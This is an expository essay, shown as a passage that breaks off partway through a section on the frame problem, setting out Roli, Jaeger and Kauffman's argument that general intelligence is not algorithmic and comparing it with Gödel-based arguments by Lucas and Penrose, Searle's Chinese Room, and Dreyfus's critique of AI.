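# Stuart Kauffman's argument that general intelligence is not algorithmic, compared with Dreyfus, Penrose, Searle and enactivism

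## What Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's. The American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks ordinary digital computers cannot achieve it, though many researchers expect them to, given the right programs and enough computing power. He argues that living things keep finding new uses for what is around them, and that no step-by-step procedure can do the same. The fullest statement of his case is *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman. His argument belongs to a family that dates back to the 1960s and includes Hubert Dreyfus's critique of rule-based AI, the claim of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines, John Searle's Chinese Room, and enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity of a living body.

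Andrea Roli is a computer scientist at the University of Bologna. When the paper came out, Johannes Jaeger worked at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna and Kauffman at the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle. Kauffman contributed the claim about uses, which he had been making for years. Kauffman (2014), in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, already held that no algorithm can list the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, find a new one. That work built on a 2012 paper in which he, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil argued that no law of nature entails the course of evolution. Kauffman told Scientific American, in *Scientific Seeker Stuart Kauffman on Free Will, God, ESP and Other Mysteries*, that this argument may be the most important thing he has done. Jaeger contributed work on organisms as agents, in which the abilities to evolve and to act both come from the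 way a living thing maintains itself.

### The terms

Roli and colleagues define an algorithm as any computational process that can run on a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of rote calculation, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A finite table specifies, for each symbol and each state of the head, what the head writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. A Turing machine is universal if it can run the program of any other Turing machine by reading that machine's table from its own tape. Real computers are finite approximations of a universal machine. The definition is deliberately broad and covers programs that never stop and, as Jaeger (2023) specifies in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, programs with random steps or several threads at once. A neural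 network on a computer chip is an algorithm in this sense, however large it is.

For AGI the authors take over a list of seven abilities from the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat:

- reasoning and problem-solving
- learning
- making inferences
- using common-sense knowledge
- setting and adjusting its own goals
- dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what it has learned

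Reasoning, learning and inference can be formalized, and Roli and colleagues grant that machines do them well. They see the difficulty in the other four. Common sense varies with place and period, so it is unclear what a general definition of it would be. Their example of ambiguity is a riddle that one of them found in the coffee room of a mathematics department. Algebra yields only a clumsy solution. To find the simple one, the solver has to stop treating the digits as numbers and look at their shapes. Each total is the number of closed loops in the digits (an 8 has two, a 6 has one).

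An affordance is something the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill, given its goals. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson. A step affords climbing, and a locked door is an obstacle to someone who wants to get in. Affordances depend on the agent as well as the surroundings, so a snake and a person face different ones in the same stairwell.

The remaining terms come from biology. Biologists of this school call an enzyme a constraint because it steers a chemical reaction and comes out unaltered. In a living cell, the constraints produce one another. Metabolism makes protein chains, the chains fold into working shapes only in the cell's regulated interior, and the interior stays regulated only because a membrane containing working proteins controls what passes in and out. Organizational closure means that the parts of a system produce and maintain one another in this way.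 A crystal lacks it, since its atoms would exist without the crystal. Organizational closure makes autopoiesis, or self-production, possible, in which the cell continually makes its own parts and its own boundary.

Roli and colleagues base their notion of an agent on self-maintenance. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so nutrients are good for it and toxins are bad for it, without anyone having specified this. An agent in this sense doesn't need consciousness or even a nervous system, so a bacterium qualifies. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses "agent" for anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors, which would include a thermostat.

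### The argument

In outline it runs as follows.

1. A general intelligence has to find new affordances. Common sense, changing goals and ambiguous situations all call for seeing that something at hand could serve a purpose it has not served before.
2. The possible uses of an object are indefinite in number, have no order among them, and do not follow from one another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within its ontology, that is, within the objects, properties and relations that the program can represent.
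4. So an algorithm cannot find a use that its ontology does not already imply.
5. Only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own. Affordances exist only relative to an agent's goals, so for an algorithm nothing is an affordance in the first place.

If all this is right, no algorithm can be an AGI, whether it runs on a stationary computer or in a robot.

The list contains two arguments. The first, about logic, is that a deductive system can derive only what its premises contain. The second is about wanting, and Roli and colleagues treat it as the deeper of the two, because a creature with something at stake has a reason to look at an object afresh and a standard for judging whether doing so helped. They write that an algorithm has no point of view, so that to it "everything and nothing is relevant at the same time."

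Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman use jury-rigging as their model of intelligence at work. In their example, someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and holds it in place with duct tape. Each object contributes a few of its physical properties, often ones unrelated to its intended use, and there is mostly no plan beforehand. The three see the same capacity in New Caledonian crows that solve multi-step puzzles, in chimpanzees learning to use tools and, in a much reduced form, in bacteria. They also see it in mathematics. Andrew Wiles described his route to Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch. Citing Penrose, they interpret finding each switch as an insight rather than a deduction.

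The argument depends mostly on its second step, the claim that an object's uses can be neither listed in advance nor deduced from one another. A screwdriver drives screws, but it also opens paint cans, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. In 2014 Kauffman said the number of such uses was infinite. The 2022 paper uses the more careful word "indefinite", since the number may or may not be infinite, but nobody can list the uses in advance, or "prestate" them, as Kauffman puts it. The uses also have no order like that of the whole numbers, so no rule leads from one use to the next. In measurement theory this makes them a merely nominal scale, a set of labels without rank or distance. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. Kauffman offered everyday evidence for this in an undated conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, which Thoughtforms Life published as *Discussion with Stuart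 Kauffman and Katherine Peil Kauffman 2*. Patent law requires an invention to be non-obvious in light of what came before, and he said it is typically non-obvious because nobody deduced it.

Kauffman and Roli (2021) go further in *The world is not a theorem*, concluding that set theory does not apply to affordances and that a mathematical theory of them is therefore impossible. The argument about AGI requires only that there is no complete list of affordances and that no affordance can be deduced from another.

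Kauffman ties this to an older idea of his, the adjacent possible. In its original chemical form, which *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes, it consists of the kinds of molecule that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual." Once one of them forms, further reactions become possible, so the space of possibilities grows as the system moves into it. His favourite biological example is the swim bladder, which in his account evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Some water got into an air-filled lung, the ratio of air to water tracked buoyancy, and a breathing organ gained a second function. This opened new ways of life to fish. Physicists normally start by fixing the space of all possible states, such as every combination of position and momentum, and then look for the law that describes how a system moves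 through it. Kauffman holds that for living things nobody can fix that space beforehand.

For step 3, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman follow the logician Saul Kripke in treating every computation as a deduction. The program and its input are the premises, and each state of the machine follows from the one before. One objection is that learning programs do induction, and diagnostic programs reason backwards from symptoms to causes. Roli and colleagues answer that both stay within categories that somebody has already drawn. To conclude from many black ravens that all ravens are black, one must already have the categories "raven" and "black". To blame a dead battery for a car that will not start, one must already have divided the car into parts with functions. Statistical reasoning has the same limit. A Bayesian program can keep refining its estimate of how well engine blocks hold down paper, but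 this will never lead it to coconuts, because it started with no hypothesis about them to update.

### The engine block and the coconut

Engine blocks and coconuts are the authors' main example, and they run it first on a planning program. Such a program receives a starting situation, a goal and a stock of actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Suppose its ontology has the engine block down as a heavy object that can serve as a paperweight. The goal is now an open coconut. A person might notice the corners of the block. The program can get there only if it already has three things: the fact that the block has hard, sharp corners, the fact that coconuts are breakable, and a rule to connect them, which one could write as

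$$\text{HardCorner}(x) \wedge \text{Breakable}(y) \rightarrow \text{CanCrack}(x, y).$$

The solution follows in one line, but only with these facts. The paperweight entry does not help, because holding down paper depends on weight, not corners. If a designer adds the missing facts, the program is only looking up a use that the designer found.

Even with a real engine block in front of it, including all the properties that nobody wrote down, a robot still has to work out which properties matter. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts. The block is its only tool, and it cannot break the coconuts by throwing them at a wall. Moving about at random, it bumps into the block, and its sensors register something hard and sharp. That reading is what it needs to solve the problem, but at this stage it is one among a great many, and the robot has no basis for keeping "hard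 and sharp" while discarding "moved to the left". AI researchers call this the frame problem.

The problem gets harder when the solution takes several steps. *What is consciousness?*, a companion paper (Kauffman and Roli, 2021), describes one such solution. The robot turns the block 40 degrees counterclockwise, tips it to 24 degrees from the floor, picks up an object that happens to be a coconut, drives it against a corner and stops before the nut is pulp. After the first turn the robot is closer to success, but no measurement available to it reflects this. Learning programs generally improve by making changes that raise a score. Here the score doesn't change until the shell cracks, so it can't guide the earlier steps, and every attempt with a physical block takes time.

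Kauffman and Roli conclude that a robot could "rarely" hit on such a sequence, and only over a time very long compared with what it has for the task. The 2022 paper answers with a flat no, although it too describes the search as blind luck on an unknown time scale. The "cannot" is therefore weaker for the robot than for the planner. A planner that lacks the rule about corners will never derive the use, whereas a robot might stumble on it. Kauffman and his co-authors deny that stumbling adds up to a chain of coordinated steps in any reasonable time. On Kauffman's own account evolution stumbles too, but it has had some four billion years and works on organisms, for which a lucky find makes the difference between dying and leaving offspring.

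Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman use LEGO to sum up the contrast. A computer program is like a world of bricks with fixed shapes and fixed ways of joining. The number of possible constructions is enormous, and unbounded if more bricks keep coming, but the bricks and the joining rule determine in advance what counts as a construction. With sticky tape and a cutter, pieces can have any shape and join at any angle, so there is no longer a list of components or a rule of combination to start from. Roli and colleagues' objection is that somebody has had to define the space open to a program, however large that space is.

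Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman apply their argument to artificial life, the field that tries to evolve digital organisms inside computers. In simulations such as Tierra and Avida, self-copying programs mutate, compete and even become parasites on one another. In their view, however, these programs exploit only the resources that the designers made exploitable when setting up the simulation. They suggest that this is why such runs always stall at some level of complexity, while life on Earth has kept producing novelties.

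### Objections, and a limit

One of several objections that Roli and colleagues anticipate is that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, might seem to be a counterexample to step 3, because nobody writes down the network's categories and it picks up patterns that no human had noticed. They concede that the network's ontology is not explicit, but reply that it is implicit in the architecture, in the choice and format of the data, and above all in the function that training maximizes or minimizes, all of which come from the designers. This holds even for training without a specific task, since somebody chose that function too. If every such choice were removed, any accidental regularity in the data would count as a finding, and the program would have no way to tell meaningful patterns from meaningless ones.

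Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman respond to the objection that programs often surprise their makers by saying that the surprise reflects the makers' limited foresight. A chess program can play a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but the move still follows from the rules and the position. For some programs, there is provably no way to learn the output without running them to the end, but they are still algorithms. The argument concerns what is impossible to deduce, rather than what is hard to predict.

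Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are more receptive to the objection that future machines may work differently. They believe the future is open, so they can hardly rule out inventions, and they confine their claim to "the current algorithmic frame of AI research." This is a smaller concession than it seems, because the frame includes everything equivalent to a universal Turing machine. A new architecture, more data or AI systems that design their own successors would all still fall inside it. A machine made of another material would fall outside it, and they suggest a robot or computing device built from living cells. Kauffman has discussed this with Levin, whose laboratory makes xenobots, small bodies that assemble themselves from frog cells and move about. He asked whether the cells in a xenobot use their properties in ways they never did in the frog, which would be jury-rigging in something people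 had made. Levin agreed with the argument about organisms and added that formal models may not capture everything that simple machines do either.

Roli and colleagues allow for powerful AI "with quite impressive and general abilities". They also accept that one can always extend a formal model to cover a newly observed behaviour. They claim only that this process never ends, and they compare it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the biologist Robert Rosen's work on models of organisms. Their thesis is compatible with a machine that does very well on a great many tasks, but not with one that chose its own goals or found a use that nothing in its design and training implied. They think the fear of machines that want to replace us is greatly exaggerated, since such machines would have to want something. They worry more about what existing algorithms, such as Facebook's, do to people's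 own agency.

### Language models

The 2022 paper mentions GPT-3 in passing and came out ten months before ChatGPT. Jaeger extended the argument to large language models in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, which appeared in a journal in February 2024. He sets out three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms make themselves and so have goals of their own. They also have no division between software and hardware. A cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them, whereas engineers design computers so that the same program runs on any suitable machine. Finally, organisms live in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems are unclear until someone defines them. An algorithm operates in a small world of code and formatted data, where every problem is already defined, even if it is too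 hard to solve.

In Jaeger's account, a language model's only task, set by its makers, is to find correlations in a vast body of text and use them to continue phrases. Whatever meaning it seems to grasp comes from relations among words, with no connection to the things the words refer to. Jaeger argues that size does not help. A large network has computational complexity, meaning that its output cannot be predicted without doing the calculation, but it lacks organizational complexity, a loop in which a system's parts produce one another. He admits that programs can imitate such loops, and that researchers have long built self-reproducing patterns in simulation. But he says no current AI works that way, and he doubts that a simulation could ever capture everything an organism can do. His verdict is a little softer than in 2022. He calls the chance that a language model will ever reach real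 agency "almost infinitesimally small", and predicts that if AGI does arrive, it will come from a biological laboratory. He would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". He accepts that algorithms beat people at well-defined tasks, including chess, scheduling and long mathematical proofs.

Kauffman's view of AI has changed little. In *Machines That Think?*, Kauffman (2015) answered the title question "NUTS", partly on the ground that the mind may be quantum-mechanical, a proposal that plays no part in the 2022 argument. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an interview published in the magazine Noema by early May, Kauffman (2026) is more positive about AI's uses. He sees "vast promise" in it for monitoring the Earth's ecosystems and for weighing many goals against one another, provided that people have stated the goals beforehand. But he maintains that AI cannot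 "invent or predict new phase spaces", the new sets of relevant variables that evolution and the economy keep creating. In *Artificial intelligence*, a short paper published on 8 July, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) apply the old reply about surprise to generative AI. They write that language models are to some extent unpredictable "but not unprestatable". Perhaps nobody can foresee what such a model will produce, but the space it draws on does not change in ways that no one could have laid out beforehand, whereas they believe the space of living things and of human art does.

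## Lucas, Penrose and Searle: proof, meaning and the computer

Kauffman argues that people can step outside any formal system while computers cannot. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas drew the same conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman cite Penrose with approval and liken their own case to Gödel's, so it matters how well Lucas and Penrose's argument works.

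### Gödel's theorem and the argument from it

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so exact that a machine could check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it.

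Gödel gave every formula a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system $F$, he could write an arithmetical sentence $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this sentence". If $F$ did prove $G_F$, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts $G_F$. So if $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $G_F$, and $G_F$ is true because this is what it expresses.

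Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to computers. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a fixed stock of basic operations and starting assumptions. With enough paper, one could write out everything it does as a chain of formulas, each following from earlier ones by a rule. The truths of arithmetic that it can produce are then the theorems of some formal system. A randomizing device makes no difference, because it may only choose among steps that the rules allow. Lucas's argument then goes like this:

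1. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's sound reasoning.
2. F has a Gödel sentence, which F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So she can do something that F cannot, and F did not capture her reasoning after all.

Adding the missing sentence to F as an axiom produces a new system with a new Gödel sentence. Even a rule that keeps adding such sentences forever is a finite rule, and the system it generates has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a definite machine and he finds something it cannot do. He only wants to show that a mind is not a machine, so one difference is enough. He doesn't claim that minds are better than machines overall, and he admits that the question machines fail on is rather trivial.

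The standard reply is aimed at step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then $G_F$ is true, and F can prove that too:

$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G_F$$

Here $\mathrm{Con}(F)$ is the arithmetical sentence expressing that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove $\mathrm{Con}(F)$. The mathematician can therefore do more than F only if she knows that F is consistent. If F contains all of her reasoning, it is unclear how she could know that.

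The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert everything, whereas people give up a belief when they see that it leads to a contradiction. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that even if we have to assume this, we might still be inconsistent. Lucas himself recalls that naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in common sense, turned out to be contradictory.

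Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that nobody can write down a system's Gödel sentence without understanding the system. If the human mind runs a program, that program may be too complicated for any human to understand, so people could be machines and never find their own Gödel sentence. Gödel himself concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable.

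### Penrose's version

Penrose starts from a related result of Turing's, which Searle (1995) sets out step by step in *The Mystery of Consciousness*. All the computations that act on a single number can be put in a numbered list, so that $C_q(n)$ is computation number $q$ acting on $n$. Let $A$ be a procedure combining every method that mathematicians know to be sound for showing that a computation never stops. If $A(q,n)$ stops, then $C_q(n)$ never does. When $q=n$, $A(n,n)$ depends on only one number, so it is on the list, say as $C_k(n)$. Setting $n=k$ makes $A(k,k)$ and $C_k(k)$ the same computation, so if it stopped, it would never stop. It therefore runs forever, which means that $A$ cannot show that $C_k(k)$ never stops. Yet anyone who trusts $A$ to be sound can follow this argument and conclude that it never stops. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by any algorithm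 that they could know to be sound.

This leaves room for an unsound algorithm, or for a sound one that nobody could know to be sound. Penrose (1996) addressed both possibilities in a reply to nine critics. He argued that people who accept a system's proofs as proofs already believe the system is sound, so they should accept its Gödel sentence as well. Mathematicians make mistakes, but they can correct them against a standard they all recognize. He thought evolution was very unlikely to have produced an unknowable algorithm, since our ancestors' survival never depended on mathematics beyond the usual axioms of set theory. If engineers produced such an algorithm through a learning process, they would at least know the process, and the argument could start from that.

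*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a more ambitious argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found the more interesting of the two. Suppose a formal system F contains every method of proof open to humans. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "F contains all my methods". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But a mathematician who reasons this way has proved the sentence from the added statement by her own methods. F′ contains both the statement and the methods, so it can prove the sentence after all. This contradiction is meant to show that no such F exists. Chalmers replied that the mistake is to assume that we know we are sound, because this assumption leads to a contradiction even if minds are not computers. Penrose thinks the problem goes away if the argument covers only statements that some particular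 computation never stops.

Few logicians accept either argument. Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's 1994 book, and Penrose admitted them but denied that they affected his conclusion. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose flaw nobody found until 1890. Penrose would call that a correctable mistake. But his argument depends on a class of statements about which mathematicians are never wrong, and he gives no way to tell, before anyone finds a mistake, whether a statement belongs to that class. These objections do not refute Gödel's either-or, which is compatible with minds being machines.

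### Insight and incompleteness in the 2022 paper

Roli and colleagues cite Penrose for the view that the insights Andrew Wiles had on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem were not algorithmic. But Gödel's argument concerns a sentence that has no proof in the system, whereas Wiles was looking for a proof that exists. A program that printed every possible deduction from the usual axioms, shortest first, would eventually print a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though it would take absurdly long. The example is therefore relevant to how people find proofs efficiently, and Wiles's description of what the search felt like cannot show whether an algorithm could do the same.

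Roli and colleagues come closer to Gödel when they draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who had argued since the 1950s that organisms are not machines. In Rosen's abstract diagram of a living thing, metabolism turns food into products, a repair process uses those products to rebuild the metabolic machinery, and the system also rebuilds the repair process. Nothing outside the organism has to make its working parts. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, and Roli and colleagues equate it with organizational closure. Using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, Rosen argued that such a system "has no largest model". By this he meant that no single formal model contains everything that all the others capture.

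Many readers took this to mean that a computer cannot simulate an organism. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's diagram in the lambda calculus, a formal system that can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, so closure as Rosen drew it is computable. Roli and colleagues accept this and read Rosen as making the weaker claim that any formal model will miss some of an organism's behaviour, however often someone extends it. They compare this claim to Gödel's theorem.

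The resemblance is limited. Gödel gave a recipe for constructing, for each system, a sentence that the system provably cannot prove. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have only examples, such as using an engine block to crack coconuts, and a model that includes the block's sharp corners can handle that one. They argue that there will always be another example because uses cannot be listed in advance, but they do not prove this as a theorem. They also remark that number theory remains perfectly usable after Gödel, because the statements it cannot prove rarely matter in practice. If the gaps in algorithms were equally rare, machines could be almost as capable as people. Their 2022 argument requires the gaps to be common, since they think that even bacteria improvise.

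In their companion paper, *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli do cite a formal result, from work they did with Abigail Devereaux and others. According to this result, no modeller inside the universe can have a complete model of it. But people are inside the universe too, so the result cannot distinguish them from computers.

### Two routes to a quantum mind

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose distinguishes four views of computation and awareness:

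- **A.** Thinking is computation, and running the right program is enough to produce awareness.
- **B.** Awareness comes from the brain's physical activity. A computer can simulate that activity, but the simulation is not aware.
- **C.** Awareness comes from the brain's physical activity, and no computer can even simulate that activity properly.
- **D.** No science can explain awareness, whether in terms of computation or of physics.

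Penrose holds C and Searle holds B. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher of physics Maudlin (1995) argued against C that a person's outward behaviour over a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose replied that a program that stored an answer to every possible question would need exponentially more memory than the person, and that whoever filled in the answers would need the understanding at issue.

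View C commits Penrose to new physics. If mathematicians do something that no computer can, and mathematicians are physical, then some physical process must be non-computable. Penrose (1990) expected to find it in a gap in present theory, the account of quantum measurement. Before a measurement, a quantum system is in a superposition of several states. Afterwards it is in one of them, and physicists do not agree on how this happens. Penrose proposes that a superposition collapses by itself, at a rate set by gravity. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff locate the relevant collapses in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. The non-computable part would be the selection of the state that remains.

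That theory does not exist yet. Gödel's method also works against an imaginary machine that can look up whether any program stops, and against still stronger machines of the same type, so the physics Penrose needs would have to go beyond all of them. Critics also doubt that delicate quantum states could last in a warm brain. Searle objects that even if no computer could simulate consciousness, it would not follow that no computer could simulate its causes.

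Kauffman and Roli start instead from affordances, which are possibilities and so do not follow the logic of facts. "The block is cracking a coconut and is not cracking it" is a contradiction, but "possibly it will and possibly it won't" is not. They argue that everything in classical physics obeys the logic of facts, so no classical system can mirror affordances. Werner Heisenberg understood quantum states as real possibilities that measurement turns into actual events. Kauffman and Roli therefore suggest that the mind becomes entangled with its surroundings and collapses the joint state, and that we experience the outcome as seeing what we could do.

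They say that their central step "must survive severe critique", and it probably does not. A system can represent possibilities without itself being in an undecided state. An ordinary weather program, for example, represents rain and no rain as both possible tomorrow without breaking any law of logic. The fact that collapse is not a deduction does not help their argument much, because a coin toss is not a deduction either.

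They cite parapsychology as evidence. They report that random number generators around the world behaved less randomly during events such as the death of Nelson Mandela, with a combined result 7.3 standard deviations from chance. They also cite telepathy, precognition and 28 experiments in which people tried to influence light passing through two slits by thought alone, with a combined result of 5.2 standard deviations. Most scientists do not accept such findings. Critics of the random-number work object that the result depends on which events and hours the analysts choose. Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried commissioned Dean Radin, who had led the two-slit work, to repeat it under stricter controls, and published the outcome in 2019. The repeat did not confirm the original effect, and a significant effect appeared in sham runs with no participants. Entanglement would not explain telepathy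 even if telepathy occurred, because in standard quantum theory it cannot carry a message.

Kauffman used to be more careful about the random-number results, writing in *Beyond the Stalemate* (2014), "I cannot attest to this". In the same paper, he interprets Penrose and Hameroff's theory as one in which flashes of consciousness accompany collapse but do nothing, whereas he wants the mind to cause the collapse and so act on the world. By contrast, Jaeger et al. (2024), in a paper about relevance, hold that their account of living agents needs no new physics.

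### The Chinese Room

Searle, an American philosopher, thought Penrose was right about minds and computers for the wrong reasons. His own argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), uses no mathematics. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and these are good answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. So running the program cannot be what makes anyone understand Chinese.

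Searle reduces this to three premises. Programs are syntactic, meaning they operate on symbols by their form alone. Minds have semantics, meaning their thoughts are about something. Syntax is not enough for semantics. He concludes that no program is a mind.

One common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of the system, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rule book and the boxes. Searle responded that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics reply that memorizing the program might create a second understander in his head, which he would not notice by introspection, just as he is unaware of most of what his brain does.

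According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world, and a program with cameras and arms could connect the symbol for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside would not know where they came from. He also noted that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also deny that a body makes up for what a program lacks, but their reason is the frame problem, in which a robot cannot tell which of its sensor readings matter.

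Searle later added what he considered a deeper argument, that nothing in physics makes an electrical pulse a symbol and people have to interpret it as one. If open is read as 1 and closed as 0, his window is a simple computer too. Whether something computes therefore depends on an observer, whereas digestion does not. Roli and colleagues similarly distinguish organisms, for which some things are good or bad whether or not anyone is watching, from machines, whose goals come from their designers.

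Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also share Searle's vocabulary, contrasting the "purely syntactic world" of algorithms with the meaning that organisms make. But they disagree with him about what a computer can do. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He accepts what he calls Weak AI, the use of computers to simulate minds, but adds that a simulated explosion is not an explosion. No machine's performance could therefore refute him. A machine's performance could count against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, because their claim that algorithms cannot jury-rig is about behaviour.

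Their answer to one objection weakens this claim. They concede that it may be impossible to distinguish a true agent from a sophisticated algorithmic mimic by observation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They describe a spot of red light at a San Francisco museum that seems to dodge visitors' hands on purpose, although a simple feedback device moves it. They reply that organisms are different because the organization that explains their goals also explains how they maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason to call a bacterium an agent and the spot of light a trick, but it does not identify anything that a mimic would fail to do. If there is no such thing, the claim about behaviour fails, leaving only a claim like Searle's about the inner nature of machines.

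Roli and colleagues also differ from Searle on consciousness. Philosophers often link the question of whether machines can want things to whether machines can have experiences, and the 2022 paper cites Searle as an example. Others reduce wanting to the kind of feedback found in a thermostat. Roli and colleagues take a middle position by basing agency on self-maintenance rather than awareness. They can therefore avoid the dispute over machine consciousness, but they have to show that self-maintenance matters for intelligence.

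The British neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness, though not intelligence, probably depends on being alive. He adopts Searle's term in the title of *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). In his theory, experience is rooted in the predictions the brain makes about the state of the body in order to keep it alive, and these predictions reach down to the metabolism of single cells. Like Jaeger, he stresses that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware, so there may be no program to copy onto a chip. He presents this as a plausible position, not a proof, and concludes that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present path. He doesn't conclude that AI will stop getting smarter, because he regards intelligence as a matter of what a system can do and sees no reason why that should require feeling anything.

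## Dreyfus, enactivism and relevance realization: how a living being tells what matters

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman care more about how an agent works out which of the countless things around it bear on what it is doing. This problem of relevance arises at an earlier stage than the ones Lucas and Searle start from, where a machine already has a formula to prove or a room has a question in Chinese. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised the problem against AI in the 1960s. Enactivists later argued that things matter to an animal because it can die, and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke proposed a mechanism by which minds pick out what is relevant.

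### Dreyfus's critique

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed research on games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by stagnation in all of them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a ten-year-old novice beat a chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw.

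Dreyfus thought the programs all failed because people rely on abilities that have no counterpart in a program that works through discrete steps. A chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board, and this draws her to a promising area before she starts counting out moves. Someone facing a new problem can see what is essential in it, and so where to begin. A listener uses context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, without going through every possible reading. Context is especially hard to program because it can depend on the details, which can in turn depend on it. A person's eyes may be recognizable only as part of the whole face, while their expression brings out a curve of the nose that nobody would notice on another face. This is a problem for a program that checks a list of features, because it needs to have the features before it can recognize the whole.

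In 1965 Dreyfus blamed researchers' optimism on a single belief, that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he reissued in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he attacked four assumptions:

- biological: the brain works with something like on/off switches
- psychological: the mind processes bits of information according to formal rules
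- epistemological: all knowledge can be put into formal rules, whether or not people use such rules
- ontological: the world consists of independent facts, each of which a separate symbol can represent

Dreyfus challenged the biological assumption by citing findings that the junctions between nerve cells add up incoming signals in a graded way, more like an analog device than a switch. Few researchers still defended the assumption by the early 1970s. The psychological assumption matters less than it seems to, since a machine might be intelligent without thinking as people do. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, took this view and held that a program could have its own way of representing everything people know.

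Dreyfus replied that the rules would never be complete. A rule holds under normal circumstances, and deciding whether the circumstances are normal takes a further rule, which has the same problem. In his view people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body, needs and customs that they have never spelled out. He took the idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A practised driver or carpenter responds directly to what is in front of her, and this skilled coping depends on a background that is not a collection of facts. Against the ontological assumption, Dreyfus pointed out that chairs would be no good for sitting if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. What a chair is depends on human bodies, tiredness, tables, manners and, he thought, an endless list of other things.

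### The frame problem

Roli and colleagues write that Dreyfus formulated the frame problem in 1965. In fact the name comes from a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, and it originally referred to something narrower. McCarthy and Hayes were using logic to let a program reason about the effects of actions. Suppose a man plans to look up a telephone number and then dial it. To prove that the plan works, the program needs to know that he still has a telephone after looking up the number. Nothing in the description of looking up a number implies this, so somebody has to add a statement such as

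$$\text{HasPhone}(x, s) \rightarrow \text{HasPhone}(x, \text{result}(\text{LookUp}, s))$$

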